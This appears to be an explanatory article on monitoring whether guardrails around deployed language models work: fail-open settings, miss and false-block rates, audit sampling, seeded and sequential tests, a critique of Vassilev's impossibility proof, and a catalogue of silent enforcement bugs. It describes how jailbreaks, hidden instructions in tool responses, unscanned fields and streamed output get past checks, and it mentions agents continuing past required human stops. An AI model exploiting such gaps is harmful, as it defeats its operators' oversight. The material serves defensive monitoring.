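# Monitoring the guardrails of deployed language-model systems: can their effectiveness be observed in real time?

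## What a guardrail monitor is and why it is separate from monitoring the model

Companies that offer a large language model to the public, as a chatbot or inside another product, rarely rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. They add guardrails, which are classifiers, word filters, fixed rules and routing logic that block, rewrite, reroute or flag the model's inputs, its outputs, and the actions it attempts through other software. Guardrails are one kind of mitigation, a term that also covers training the model to refuse, limiting who gets access, and banning accounts.

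A guardrail can fail because its classifier crashes, a software update disconnects it, or users phrase requests in ways that its training data did not contain. A guardrail monitor is a separate process that measures whether the guardrail is running, whether it receives the traffic it should check, and whether its decisions are correct. Published work does not always distinguish the guardrail from its monitor. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026), for example, uses "runtime monitor" to mean the guardrail itself, the component that inspects requests and tool calls.

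An operator can learn within minutes that a guardrail has stopped responding, but harmful requests that a working guardrail misses are much harder to detect. They look the same in the logs as harmless ones, so they go unnoticed until someone reads them or discovers the harm.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to read a supplier's invoice and pay it. The assistant is an agent, meaning the model can call tools, in this case one to open files and one to make payments.

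The employee's message first goes through an input check. *Guardrail Types*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists what such checks commonly look for: unsafe content, off-topic requests, personal data to mask, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A monitor at this point counts messages when they arrive and again when the check returns a verdict. If the counts differ, some messages never reached the guardrail.

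The model then processes the message. If it refuses, the refusal comes from its training and is not part of the guardrail. If it goes ahead, it proposes a tool call to open the invoice, and the text of the invoice comes back as a tool response. Both should be checked separately, since an invoice can carry hidden instructions aimed at the model. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points at which a guardrail can scan: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are still in preview and exist only for agents. An agent's guardrail completely overrides that of the underlying model, so if a developer gives the agent a violence check for input and output only, nothing scans its tool calls or tool responses for violence. Some preview controls have no effect on agents, even when a developer has added them to the agent's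 guardrail. A monitor at this step has to count actual scans, because the configuration can list checks that never run.

An output check screens the model's answer before the employee sees it. The system then has to act on the verdict from every check. NVIDIA's library can filter, edit or block an answer, while Foundry can annotate it, with or without blocking it. Model Armor, Google's screening service, can either inspect only or inspect and block. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on project-wide protection selects the inspect-only mode by default. In that mode, a harmful prompt is logged but still reaches the model. The monitor's last task for each request is therefore to compare each verdict with what the system did next. Liao reproduced a case in which a detector returned a positive match and the surrounding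 software released the output anyway.

Sometimes a guardrail returns no verdict. It fails open when a fault lets through more than the operator intended, and fails closed when a fault blocks more. Google's integration fails open, so if Model Armor is unreachable or hits an internal error, the request continues unscreened. Cloudflare's gateway can fail either way, depending on the settings. It blocks the request if the operator has set at least one hazard category to "block", and lets it proceed unevaluated where the setting is "flag". When a guardrail fails open without an error message and the application keeps working, this is a silent failure. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, says in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal answer with no block signal does not prove that any screening took place, and that operators should track skipped checks separately from clean verdicts.

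### Misses, false blocks and the rates built on them

A guardrail that either blocks or allows a request has two possible correct outcomes and two possible wrong ones. This table uses invented numbers for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Guardrail lets it through | Guardrail blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Miss (false negative): 5 | Correct block: 95 |
| Harmless request | Correct pass: 9,801 | False block (false positive): 99 |

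The detection rate here is 95%, and the false-block rate is 1% (99 of 9,900 harmless requests). Together, these rates are the guardrail's operating point. Operators move it by changing the threshold at which a classifier's score counts as a detection. On Foundry, the threshold is a severity level. "Low" flags mildly harmful content and everything worse, while "High" flags only the most severe content.

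The block rate, the share of all traffic on which the guardrail intervenes, is 194 in 10,000, or 1.94%. It is the easiest figure to get but a poor guide to the others, because a wave of attacks and an over-strict filter both raise it. In the example, slightly more than half of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the guardrail blocks only 1% of harmless requests.

Coverage is the share of its intended traffic that a guardrail actually checks. It limits how many harmful requests the guardrail can catch. If the guardrail in the table checked only 80% of requests, and harmful requests were equally common among the rest, it would catch 76% of the harmful requests instead of 95%. Google's integration, for example, does not screen documents or file uploads such as PDFs, which would matter for the invoice.

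Real guardrails can do far worse than the invented one. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three openly available guardrail models on 13 labelled datasets of attacks, harmful prompts and ordinary text. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged, and flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. Because several of the datasets consist of deliberate attacks, these figures don't estimate what the same models would miss in everyday use, but they do show how much the operating point depends on the traffic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found the same problem using only harmless text. They set the thresholds of several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of ordinary instructions, but the safeguards blocked different percentages of other harmless collections.

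The table also leaves out a third verdict that many systems use, sending the case to a human. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested one set of hand-written rules and four language-model judges on actions proposed by agents. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked, and one judge answered "review" on 47 of them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted "review" as a catch or a miss. An operator has to decide how to count it before interpreting any miss rate, and that decision depends on whether someone is available to review the cases.

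### What "real time" can mean

In its strictest sense, "real time" means before the response reaches the user. Guardrails work on this timescale, which delays responses. Cloudflare says its check typically adds about 500 milliseconds per request. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that three guardrails together raised the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. A monitor could in principle also check every guardrail decision before the response is delivered, but this would add further delay, and a monitor that could overrule the guardrail would be a second guardrail that itself needed monitoring.

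Vendors of monitoring software usually use "real time" to mean within minutes. Elastic advertises "real-time visibility into AI safety mechanisms" for a dashboard of counts and averages, and suggests an alert when the guardrail's average latency passes 500 milliseconds. *How to Create a CloudWatch Dashboard to Monitor Amazon Bedrock Inference Workloads*, a guide on Amazon's support site AWS re:Post, sums requests over one-minute periods. Seeded tests also fit this timescale. In these tests, the operator sends requests with a known correct decision through the live system every few minutes or every hour to check that the guardrail still gets them right.

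Finding out how the guardrail treats real users takes longer, often days. The operator has to draw an audit sample from real traffic and have people or a stronger model label each item as harmful or harmless before anyone can count the misses. The operator can therefore detect a crash in real time but cannot measure the miss rate that quickly.

### Why the model's own metrics do not suffice

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and an output check catches 95% of the harmful answers it does give. Of a million harmful requests, the model answers 10,000, and 500 of those answers reach the user. The leakage, meaning the share of harmful requests that get past every layer, is 0.05%. If the output check stops working without raising an alert, all 10,000 answers reach the user and leakage rises to 1%, twenty times the original rate.

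The model still refuses 99% of harmful requests, at the same speed and with the same number of errors. The whole system may respond slightly faster because it has one fewer step. If the input check had stopped instead, the model would have refused more requests, because it would have received harmful prompts that the check used to block. But refusals also rise when more people attack the system, and only the guardrail's own records show which of the two has happened.

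These proportions are plausible. In NVIDIA's test, a chatbot handled 75% of policy violations correctly with only its written instructions and 98.9% with three guardrails added. If all three guardrails had stopped working, the share of violations that went undetected would have risen from 1.1% to 25%, more than twentyfold. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the test covered only 215 interactions, so the 1.1% represents only a few cases.

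Operators seldom know whether a classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers the model does give. They have a detection rate from some benchmark of harmful material in general, and applying it to the requests that got past the model assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently. Under that assumption, the miss rates multiply, so the estimated risk quickly becomes tiny. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts with a technique that has a 0.01 chance of failure and reaches 0.0000000001 by adding others that fail independently. But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the classifier for the same reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

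The correction has an exact form. If the model misses a share *m* and the guardrail a share *g* of the same harmful inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 when they are independent), then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, the share that both miss is

$$mg + \rho\sqrt{mg\,(1-m)(1-g)}$$

With the example's miss rates of 1% and 5%, the square root is about 0.022, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises leakage from 0.05% to 0.27%. At a correlation of about 0.44, the highest these two rates allow, leakage reaches 1% because the check misses everything the model misses and adds no protection. Correlation also reduces how much leakage rises when the guardrail silently stops. At 0.1, leakage rises to 1%, less than a fourfold increase, but only because the working guardrail was catching less than its benchmark score implied.

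Yang found both correlated and nearly independent failures between layers. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that called for a block. If their failures were independent, 1.1% of those actions would have passed both, but 5.2% did. When a judge with the same 10.5% miss rate was paired with a rule layer of 174 text patterns that missed 13.4%, 1.3% passed both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures. This near-independence may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defences, which Yang did not test, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on a stack of seven safeguards. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the whole stack let through more than estimates from the separate layers predicted. It also wrongly refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts,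 compared with a predicted 60%. A monitor that tests each layer alone can therefore underestimate both leakage and wrongful refusals, which is a reason to send test requests through the entire path as well.

### What a platform records at once

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a service called Bedrock through which customers use language models and attach guardrails to them. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists what the service reports about a guardrail while it runs. These are the main entries:

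| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| Invocations | Requests to the guardrail |
| InvocationsIntervened | Requests on which the guardrail intervened |
| InvocationLatency | Time the guardrail took, in milliseconds |
| InvocationClientErrors, InvocationServerErrors | Requests that ended in an error on the customer's or on AWS's side |
| InvocationThrottles | Requests that the system held back to limit load |
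| TextUnitCount | Amount of text the guardrail's policies processed |

Customers can split most of these metrics by input and output and by guardrail version, and can split interventions by type of policy, such as banned words or sensitive information. If the block rate halves on the day a new version goes live, that version is the first thing to check. AWS counts throttled requests neither as invocations nor as errors, so an operator who watches only those two numbers would mistake throttling for low traffic.

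Operators can calculate coverage from two counts. For text, AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines these as the characters guarded and the total characters, and AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* does the same for images. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* describes a separate group of metrics for the model's request volume, latency, token use and errors. Dividing guardrail invocations by model invocations gives a rough check that the application still calls its guardrail. If that ratio suddenly drops, the operator may have found a failure that no error count would reveal.

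Operators can see from these numbers what a guardrail decided, but they cannot directly determine whether it decided correctly. An intervention may be a false block, and a request without an intervention may be a miss. Faulkner and colleagues call this problem an "observability gap". It is worse where privacy terms forbid anyone to read the prompts.

It is easy to set a target that a broken guardrail would meet. For guardrails that check whether an answer sticks to a reference text, Elastic proposes that 99.5% of answers should count as good. Its query counts an answer as good if the guardrail reported no violation or if the record has no violation field. A guardrail that had stopped detecting violations would therefore score 100%. NVIDIA could report its 98.9% figure because each of the 215 interactions came with an expected response, which live traffic lacks.

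## What live traffic can and cannot reveal, in theory

An operator watching live traffic can count the requests that arrived and the requests the guardrail blocked, and has to infer from these two counts how many harmful requests got through.

### The block rate: one number, three unknowns

Every blocked request is either harmful or harmless. If *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate, the block rate *b* is

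$$b = hd + (1-h)f$$

The operator can read *b* off a dashboard. The other three are unknown, and many combinations of them produce the same block rate.

Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The block rate is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.59%. The table shows this calculation for a million requests, along with three ways things can go wrong.

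| Situation | Harmful requests | Detection rate | False-block rate | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 5,895 | 100 |
| Detection halves | 1,000 | 45% | 0.5% | 5,445 | 550 |
| Detection halves and false blocks rise | 1,000 | 45% | 0.545% | 5,895 | 550 |
| A new attack that the guardrail never catches | 2,000 | 45% | 0.5% | 5,890 | 1,100 |

When detection halves, the block rate falls only from 0.59% to about 0.54%, although more than five times as many harmful requests get through. A rise in false blocks from 0.5% to 0.545% hides even that small fall. In the last row, attackers send 1,000 requests phrased in a new way. The guardrail still catches 90% of the old kind but none of the new, so misses rise elevenfold while the number of blocks barely changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives the same reason for not relying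 on a safety classifier's block rate: harm that the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic and doesn't change the block count.

If nothing else changed, an operator with enough traffic could still spot the fall in the second row. Chance moves a count of 5,895 by about 77 either way, so a drop of 450 would stand out. But the harmful share changes whenever an attack starts or stops, and the false-block rate can change too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a case where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update to the model whose internal states the guardrail reads.

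Labelling a sample of the blocked requests helps a little. In the normal case about 15% of them are harmful, so the operator can estimate that the guardrail catches about 900 harmful requests per million. In the third row that figure drops to 450, which no longer looks normal. But it would also drop to 450 if detection stayed at 90% and the number of harmful requests fell by half. In the last row detection halves while harmful requests double, so the figure stays at 900 (45% of 2,000 instead of 90% of 1,000). The operator now knows *f* and the product *hd* quite well, but not *h* or *d* separately.

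An operator who had measured *d* and *f* elsewhere could solve the equation for the harmful share, *h* = (*b* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). With exact inputs, this returns the correct 0.1%. But because harm is so rare, a tiny error in the false-block rate can greatly distort the result. If the operator took that rate to be 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the answer would be 0.04%, and with anything above 0.59% it would be negative.

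The guardrail's internal states may contain some of the missing information. Sandoval and Topcu trained small classifiers to read a safety classifier's internal states and estimate the chance that each verdict was wrong, then counted suspicious verdicts without labelling any new traffic. They simulated ten attack campaigns, each from a category of harm they had left out of training. Their monitor raised an alarm on all ten, but at the first alarm the campaign made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, more than a hundred times the harmful share in the example. They acknowledge that the monitor can miss a change that doesn't affect its counts.

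### Audit samples: looking for misses among the requests that passed

Auditing a random sample of passed requests can reveal misses, but the sample has to be large. In the normal case, 994,105 of the million requests pass and 100 of those are harmful, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance that a sample of *n* requests contains no misses is roughly (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 30,000 requests. If each label takes 30 seconds, a 95% chance of finding at least one miss requires 250 hours of labeling.

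A single miss is also a poor basis for an estimate. To estimate the miss rate to within about 20%, the operator needs to find around 96 misses, which means labelling some 950,000 items. A sample of 30,000 is better at revealing a large deterioration, because it should contain about 3 misses normally and about 17 after detection has halved. If it contains none, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1 passed request in 10,000 is harmful, which still allows up to about 100 misses a day on a service with a million daily requests.

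Operators can cut the cost by sampling suspicious items more heavily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, where it has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that broke a given rule. Each item gets a sampling weight

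$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where *C* is the number of views, *s* is a risk score from an existing safety model, and the exponents set how strongly each one counts. The small constant ε guarantees that even an item with a negligible risk score has some chance of selection. After labelling, the system divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item that was ten times likelier to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. The risk score decides only which items to look at. A bad score makes the estimate less precise, but on average it does not push the estimate up or down.

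In the example, suppose a risk score picks out 10,000 of a million passed requests as suspicious, and 80 of the 100 misses are among them. One in 125 of these suspicious requests is then a miss, so labelling about 370 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 30,000 labels without the score.

The remaining 20 misses are hard to estimate. Suppose the operator labels 1,500 items from the suspicious group and 1,500 from the other 990,000. Each labeled item from the larger group then represents 660 requests. About 97% of the time, the sample from that group contains no misses and the operator estimates a total of around 80; the other 3% of the time, it contains one and the estimate rises to around 740. These estimates average to the correct total of 100, but any single audit is unlikely to come close to it.

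Dobi and colleagues check for this using the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 1,530, so for anything unrelated to the risk score, the 3,000 labels are about as informative as half that number drawn at random. The new attack in the table would be such a case if its wording evaded the risk score as well as the guardrail. The large group would then contain about 1,020 misses, and roughly one audit in five would still find none of them. Risk scores often come from models trained on the same known attacks as the guardrail, so both are likely to miss the same attacks.

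Labelling with a language model makes large samples affordable, but the operator then has to correct the count for the model's mistakes.

### Seeded tests: known answers, but only to the questions asked

With seeded tests, the operator doesn't have to search for rare harmful requests or label them, because every test can be a harmful request. In the example, the operator would have to sift through 200,000 live requests to collect 200 harmful ones.

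Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of some kind of harmful request, and the operator sends 200 varied examples through the live system. The guardrail will miss 10 on average. If detection falls to 85%, it will miss 30. An alarm set at 20 or more misses would go off in about 0.3% of batches when detection is still 95%, and fail to go off in about 1.5% when it has fallen to 85%. Larger falls can be detected with far fewer tests. The halving of detection that was hard to find in the block rate would raise the expected misses in a batch of only 20 tests from 2 to 11.

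These percentages assume that the operator draws new examples from a large pool each time. If the operator instead repeats the same 200 requests, and the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the count should not vary, so any change means that something in the system has changed.

Changes in what users send cannot affect a seeded test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses this property to monitor a language model that scores the quality of another system's answers. When the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the scoring model has changed. Li therefore has the scoring model regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items, so that only a change in the scoring model can shift the results. Similarly, if a guardrail's block rate jumps while its seeded results do not change, a change in traffic is the likelier explanation.

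The same property limits what seeded tests can show. In the last row of the table, the guardrail misses every request of a new kind, but seeded tests of the old kind still show 90% detection. Faulkner and colleagues likewise object that audits built from researchers' own prompts measure performance on those prompts, not on the traffic a deployed system receives. An operator who reports "95% detection" from seeded tests has therefore measured detection on a chosen list of attacks, and the results don't show how closely that list resembles current attacks.

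Pooling the test results can also hide a failure confined to one kind of harm. If the 200 tests cover ten kinds of harm, with 20 tests each, and detection of one kind falls from 95% to 50%, total misses rise from 10 to 19 on average, just below the alarm threshold. Misses within that category rise from 1 to 10, which is easy to notice. In a related experiment on answer quality, Li likewise found that a single test on pooled scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whatever the sampling budget, while separate tests for each topic did.

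### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

The alarm at 20 misses works well for one batch. But an operator who runs a fresh batch every hour for 30 days runs 720 batches, with about an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking after every result makes the false-alarm problem worse. Li applied a standard statistical test, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, each time a new score arrived, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also delay real ones.

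Sequential tests solve this by adding up the evidence across all results so far, with a limit on false alarms that holds however often the operator looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a method that works for any bounded measure of error. For seeded tests it goes as follows:

1. The operator chooses the error to track (here, the share of harmful tests that the guardrail misses), the increase to tolerate, and the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, say 1%.
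2. While the guardrail is in good order, the operator runs a reference set of tests and calculates an upper confidence bound on its miss rate. The true rate may lie above this bound with a probability of at most 0.5%.
3. After each new result, the operator calculates a lower confidence bound on the current miss rate. This bound has to be "time-uniform", meaning that the chance of it ever rising above the true rate, at any point in the stream, is at most 0.5%.
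4. If the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the upper bound on the old rate plus the tolerated increase, the operator raises the alarm. Otherwise the test continues with the next result.

If the reference set gives an upper bound of 7% and the operator tolerates 3 percentage points more, the alarm goes off once the lower bound passes 10%. A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, and the chances of those errors add up to 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that this guarantee holds under continuous monitoring, even if the traffic keeps drifting.

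A simpler test, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses for yes-or-no safety outcomes, shows why a limit can hold however many times the operator looks at the data. The operator starts with a score of 1 and, after each result, multiplies it by the probability of that result if the guardrail has degraded, divided by its probability if the guardrail is healthy. If a healthy guardrail misses 5% of the time and a degraded one misses 15%, each miss multiplies the score by 3 (0.15/0.05) and each catch multiplies it by about 0.895 (0.85/0.95).

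While the guardrail stays healthy, the average multiplier is 1, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000 dollars, no matter how long the game lasts. This result is Ville's inequality. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 1,000, a healthy guardrail therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting it off.

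If the miss rate has risen to 15%, the score reaches 1,000 after about 100 tests on average. If it has risen only to 10%, the same multipliers take about 700 tests. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a similar result for a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when the harmful change is larger. With one seeded test a minute, an operator would notice the rise to 15% in under two hours and the rise to 10% in about twelve.

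The guarantee depends on the healthy miss rate being no higher than the 5% entered at the start. If it is really 7%, the game favours the gambler, and false alarms will exceed the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when the probabilities come from a calibration sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The results need not be independent, though, and the operator may choose each test based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on this freedom. An operator who sees two misses on one kind of request could then concentrate on that kind.

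If a guardrail works well for a long time before it fails, the failure takes longer to detect. By then the gambler has lost nearly everything and needs many misses to recover. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, old good results also hold down the running average. They suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. The operator can then no longer limit the probability of ever having a false alarm and instead has to control the average time before one occurs.

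A sequential test on audited traffic can proceed only as fast as people or models label the items, and a misleading label counts as evidence just like any other label.

### Vassilev's argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

However many seeded tests an operator runs, most possible requests remain untested. In May 2026 the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a mathematical proof that some requests will always get through. The US standards agency NIST announced the proof in June. Its author, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, said in the announcement that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts."

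In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) builds on Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, according to which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He starts from an idealised system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. He argues that its policy must block infinitely many prompts, because anyone could put a harmless sentence in front of the longest blocked prompt and get a longer one that the policy should also block.

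He then considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The statement here is "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. A program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to specify *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output an *x*, the statement proved about *x* would be false, because a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*. So for large *n* the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many blocked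 prompts.

This does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev even takes *x* from the set of prompts he has defined as blocked. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths, and a guardrail that blocks every prompt is a very short rule that no prompt evades. It would be useless, but it is a counterexample to the conclusion as stated. A proof that rules it out would need to require that harmless requests get through, and the theorem has no such condition.

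The assumption of unlimited prompts matters too, because real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can take in at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a complete list of correct verdicts could exist in principle. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but its unprovable statement again concerns program length, and one branch of the proof covers the possibility that the statement is false, which leaves no unprovable truth. He is more convincing on the practical point that context windows are so large that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in them.

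Two papers identify theoretical limits on what filters can detect. *LLM Censorship* (2023) uses Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It follows that no filter can reliably tell, for every program in a prompt or an answer, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, though not necessarily all, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

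Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it does not establish how often a guardrail fails in ordinary use, because the theorems contain no frequencies. The detection rate *d* is an average over the harmful requests that people send. A prompt that would defeat the guardrail adds no misses if nobody sends it, while a single jailbreak that spreads on a forum can account for most of them. A guardrail with infinitely many weaknesses could therefore catch 99.9% of the harmful requests it receives, or only 10%, and attackers who adapt can push the rate from the higher figure towards the lower. Vassilev's conclusion would rule out a guarantee that nothing gets through, but no finite number of tests could have provided one anyway.

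Vassilev's advice does not depend on the theorem. He stresses that the proof provides no method for finding the prompts, so defenders can still try to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. In NIST's announcement, he recommends that defenders constantly test their own systems with attacks, regularly update the guardrails against newly found prompts, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. For a guardrail monitor, this means adding each newly found prompt to the seeded tests and remeasuring the reference miss rate after every update, because the old rate was measured on the previous version of the guardrail.

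## Software tests: does the guardrail still see the evidence and act on it?

Adding newly found attacks to the seeded tests helps only if the guardrail's verdicts still take effect. Even if a classifier can recognise a harmful request, the software around it can fail to pass it the request or lose its verdict. Liao documented 18 such failures, reconstructing each from a fix that the software's developers had published.

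### A match that blocked nothing

One of the cases comes from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, which includes a guardrail that compares text with patterns the operator has written, such as a forbidden word or the format of a credit-card number. In the version Liao tested, the model's output matched a pattern and the detector reported the match, but the library released the output anyway.

The detector only returns a record of the text, whether any pattern matched, and which patterns did. Another piece of code, the output mapping, has to turn this record into a decision to allow or block the text, and the faulty version had no mapping for this detector. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* describes the library's default for such cases, which blocks the text if the result is "false" or a number below 0.5 and allows it otherwise. A record is neither, so every match would pass under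 this default. Liao does not trace the failure to the default, but it is the likely explanation.

The repair added the missing mapping, and the library then blocked the same text. NVIDIA has since removed the default too. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a guardrail must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and the library no longer infers one from other values. A decision to transform the text still has no effect on answers that the system streams to the user piece by piece.

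An operator would have had trouble noticing the original fault on a dashboard. The detector ran normally and caused no errors. It blocked nothing, but a filter for rare text may block nothing for days even when it works. If this one had never worked, there was also no earlier block rate to compare with.

ajv009, a contributor to the web-publishing software Drupal, found a fault with the same outward effect. *Implement processOutput() in RegexpGuardrail* explains that Drupal's pattern filter for model outputs always returned "pass" without running the pattern. In NeMo, by contrast, the detector had found the text but the decision was missing. The Drupal repair still leaves streamed answers unchecked, because the filter runs before the text is complete.

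### What a canary contract contains

Liao's test for these failures is called a canary contract. The canary is a harmless marker that the guardrail should stop, such as the name of a forbidden tool, an invented password or a word that matches a pattern. The contract has five fields:

| Field | What it fixes | In the NeMo case |
|---|---|---|
| Version pair | The version just before the repair and the repaired version | Without and with the output mapping |
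| Intended boundary | What the older version should already have stopped | Output that matches a forbidden pattern |
| Placement | The one place where the marker appears | The model's output |
| Visibility check | Whether the guardrail detected the marker | The detector reports a match |
| Decision check | Whether the system then took the right action | The older version releases the output, the repaired one blocks it |

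Counting faults against the intended boundary excludes ordinary new features. If nobody expected the older version to check images, for example, its failure to check them is not a fault. Liao therefore required evidence of what was intended. This evidence came from an existing test in eight cases, developers' discussions in five, settings or documentation in four, and how the software treated an equivalent input in one.

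Where the marker is placed matters more than how it is worded. Suppose a guardrail reads the usual field for chat messages but not a newer field that can also carry the user's text. A tester who puts a jailbreak prompt in both fields will see the guardrail block it and conclude that the guardrail works. To expose the gap, the marker must appear only in the newer field.

### Why detection and action need separate checks

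A test that looked only at the detector would have passed the faulty version of NeMo. *ToolContractGate* (2026) shows that a guardrail can detect every unsafe call in a test and block none of them. Its gate checks an agent's tool calls against trusted descriptions of the tools, and its test set has 35 unsafe calls and 10 safe ones. In normal operation, the gate detected all 35 unsafe calls, blocked 29, sent three for review and let three through with a warning. In warn-only mode, it still detected all 35 but blocked none and sent none for review. In "shadow" mode, which records what the gate would have decided, it again reached 32 decisions to block or review but allowed all 45 calls. An operator who counted only detections could not tell the three modes apart.

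Checking only the final action causes a different problem, because something other than the guardrail under test may have stopped the marker. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking the work that AI agents hand to one another, lists five reasons why a check may stay silent in a test:

- The test never produced the fault that the check looks for.
- An earlier check stopped the process first.
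- The agent corrected the fault itself.
- The check was reading the wrong field.
- The content was fine, so the check was right to stay silent.

Only the last is evidence that the check works. A tester who has a record of both detection and action can rule out most of the others.

### Eighteen cases and four ways to lose the evidence

Liao looked for candidates in public bug reports and code changes. One search produced 195 promising references, which led to nine new cases. Liao also searched issue histories, scanned code changes and reviewed projects one by one, so dividing the 18 total cases by 195 does not give a success rate. To count, a case had to fail in the older version and work in the repaired one, with the same marker and the same result on every run. Liao excluded crashes and faults that blocked too much, since neither is a silent loss of protection.

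The 18 cases come from 11 groups of projects. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many providers' models, accounts for four, and Promptfoo for three. In 14 cases, the fault affected enforcement:

- In five, content got through that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote.
- In three, an agent carried on past a point where it should have stopped or waited for a human.
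- In six, a safety check, a limit on tool use or an updated rule never took effect.

In three of the four remaining cases, evidence did not reach a prompt about safety or a component that evaluates safety. In the fourth, it was hidden from a monitoring channel. One of the 14 enforcement cases is weaker because Liao demonstrated its effect only on a synthetic stand-in for the real component.

Liao sorts the cases into four families by where the path from evidence to decision first broke. The NeMo case is one of five in the adapter family, in which the guardrail produces a verdict but the code that should turn it into an action is missing or faulty.

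Five more are carrier failures, where the evidence sits in a different object from the one the guardrail reads. One occurred in Invariant, a tool that checks agents' actions against rules and discards violations not marked as pending. When a forbidden tool call was nested inside a message, Invariant found it but discarded the violation, because the "pending" mark was attached only to the outer message. The canary for this case is a forbidden call that appears only in the nested position.

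The four authority failures arise when two records describe the same event and the guardrail relies on the wrong one. For instance, a tool call can appear in structured data while the text field beside it looks harmless. If the framework acts on the structured data but the guardrail reads the text, the call goes through. Liao tests for this by making the two records disagree and checking which one the guardrail follows.

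The last four are surface failures, in which the software has gained a new way to send or receive content, such as images, streamed answers or a new request format, but the guardrail still inspects only the old ones. The *v1.91.3* release notes for LiteLLM describe a fault like this in the handling of the Responses API, a newer request format from OpenAI. Text guardrails had been scanning an empty payload, finding nothing wrong and letting the request proceed.

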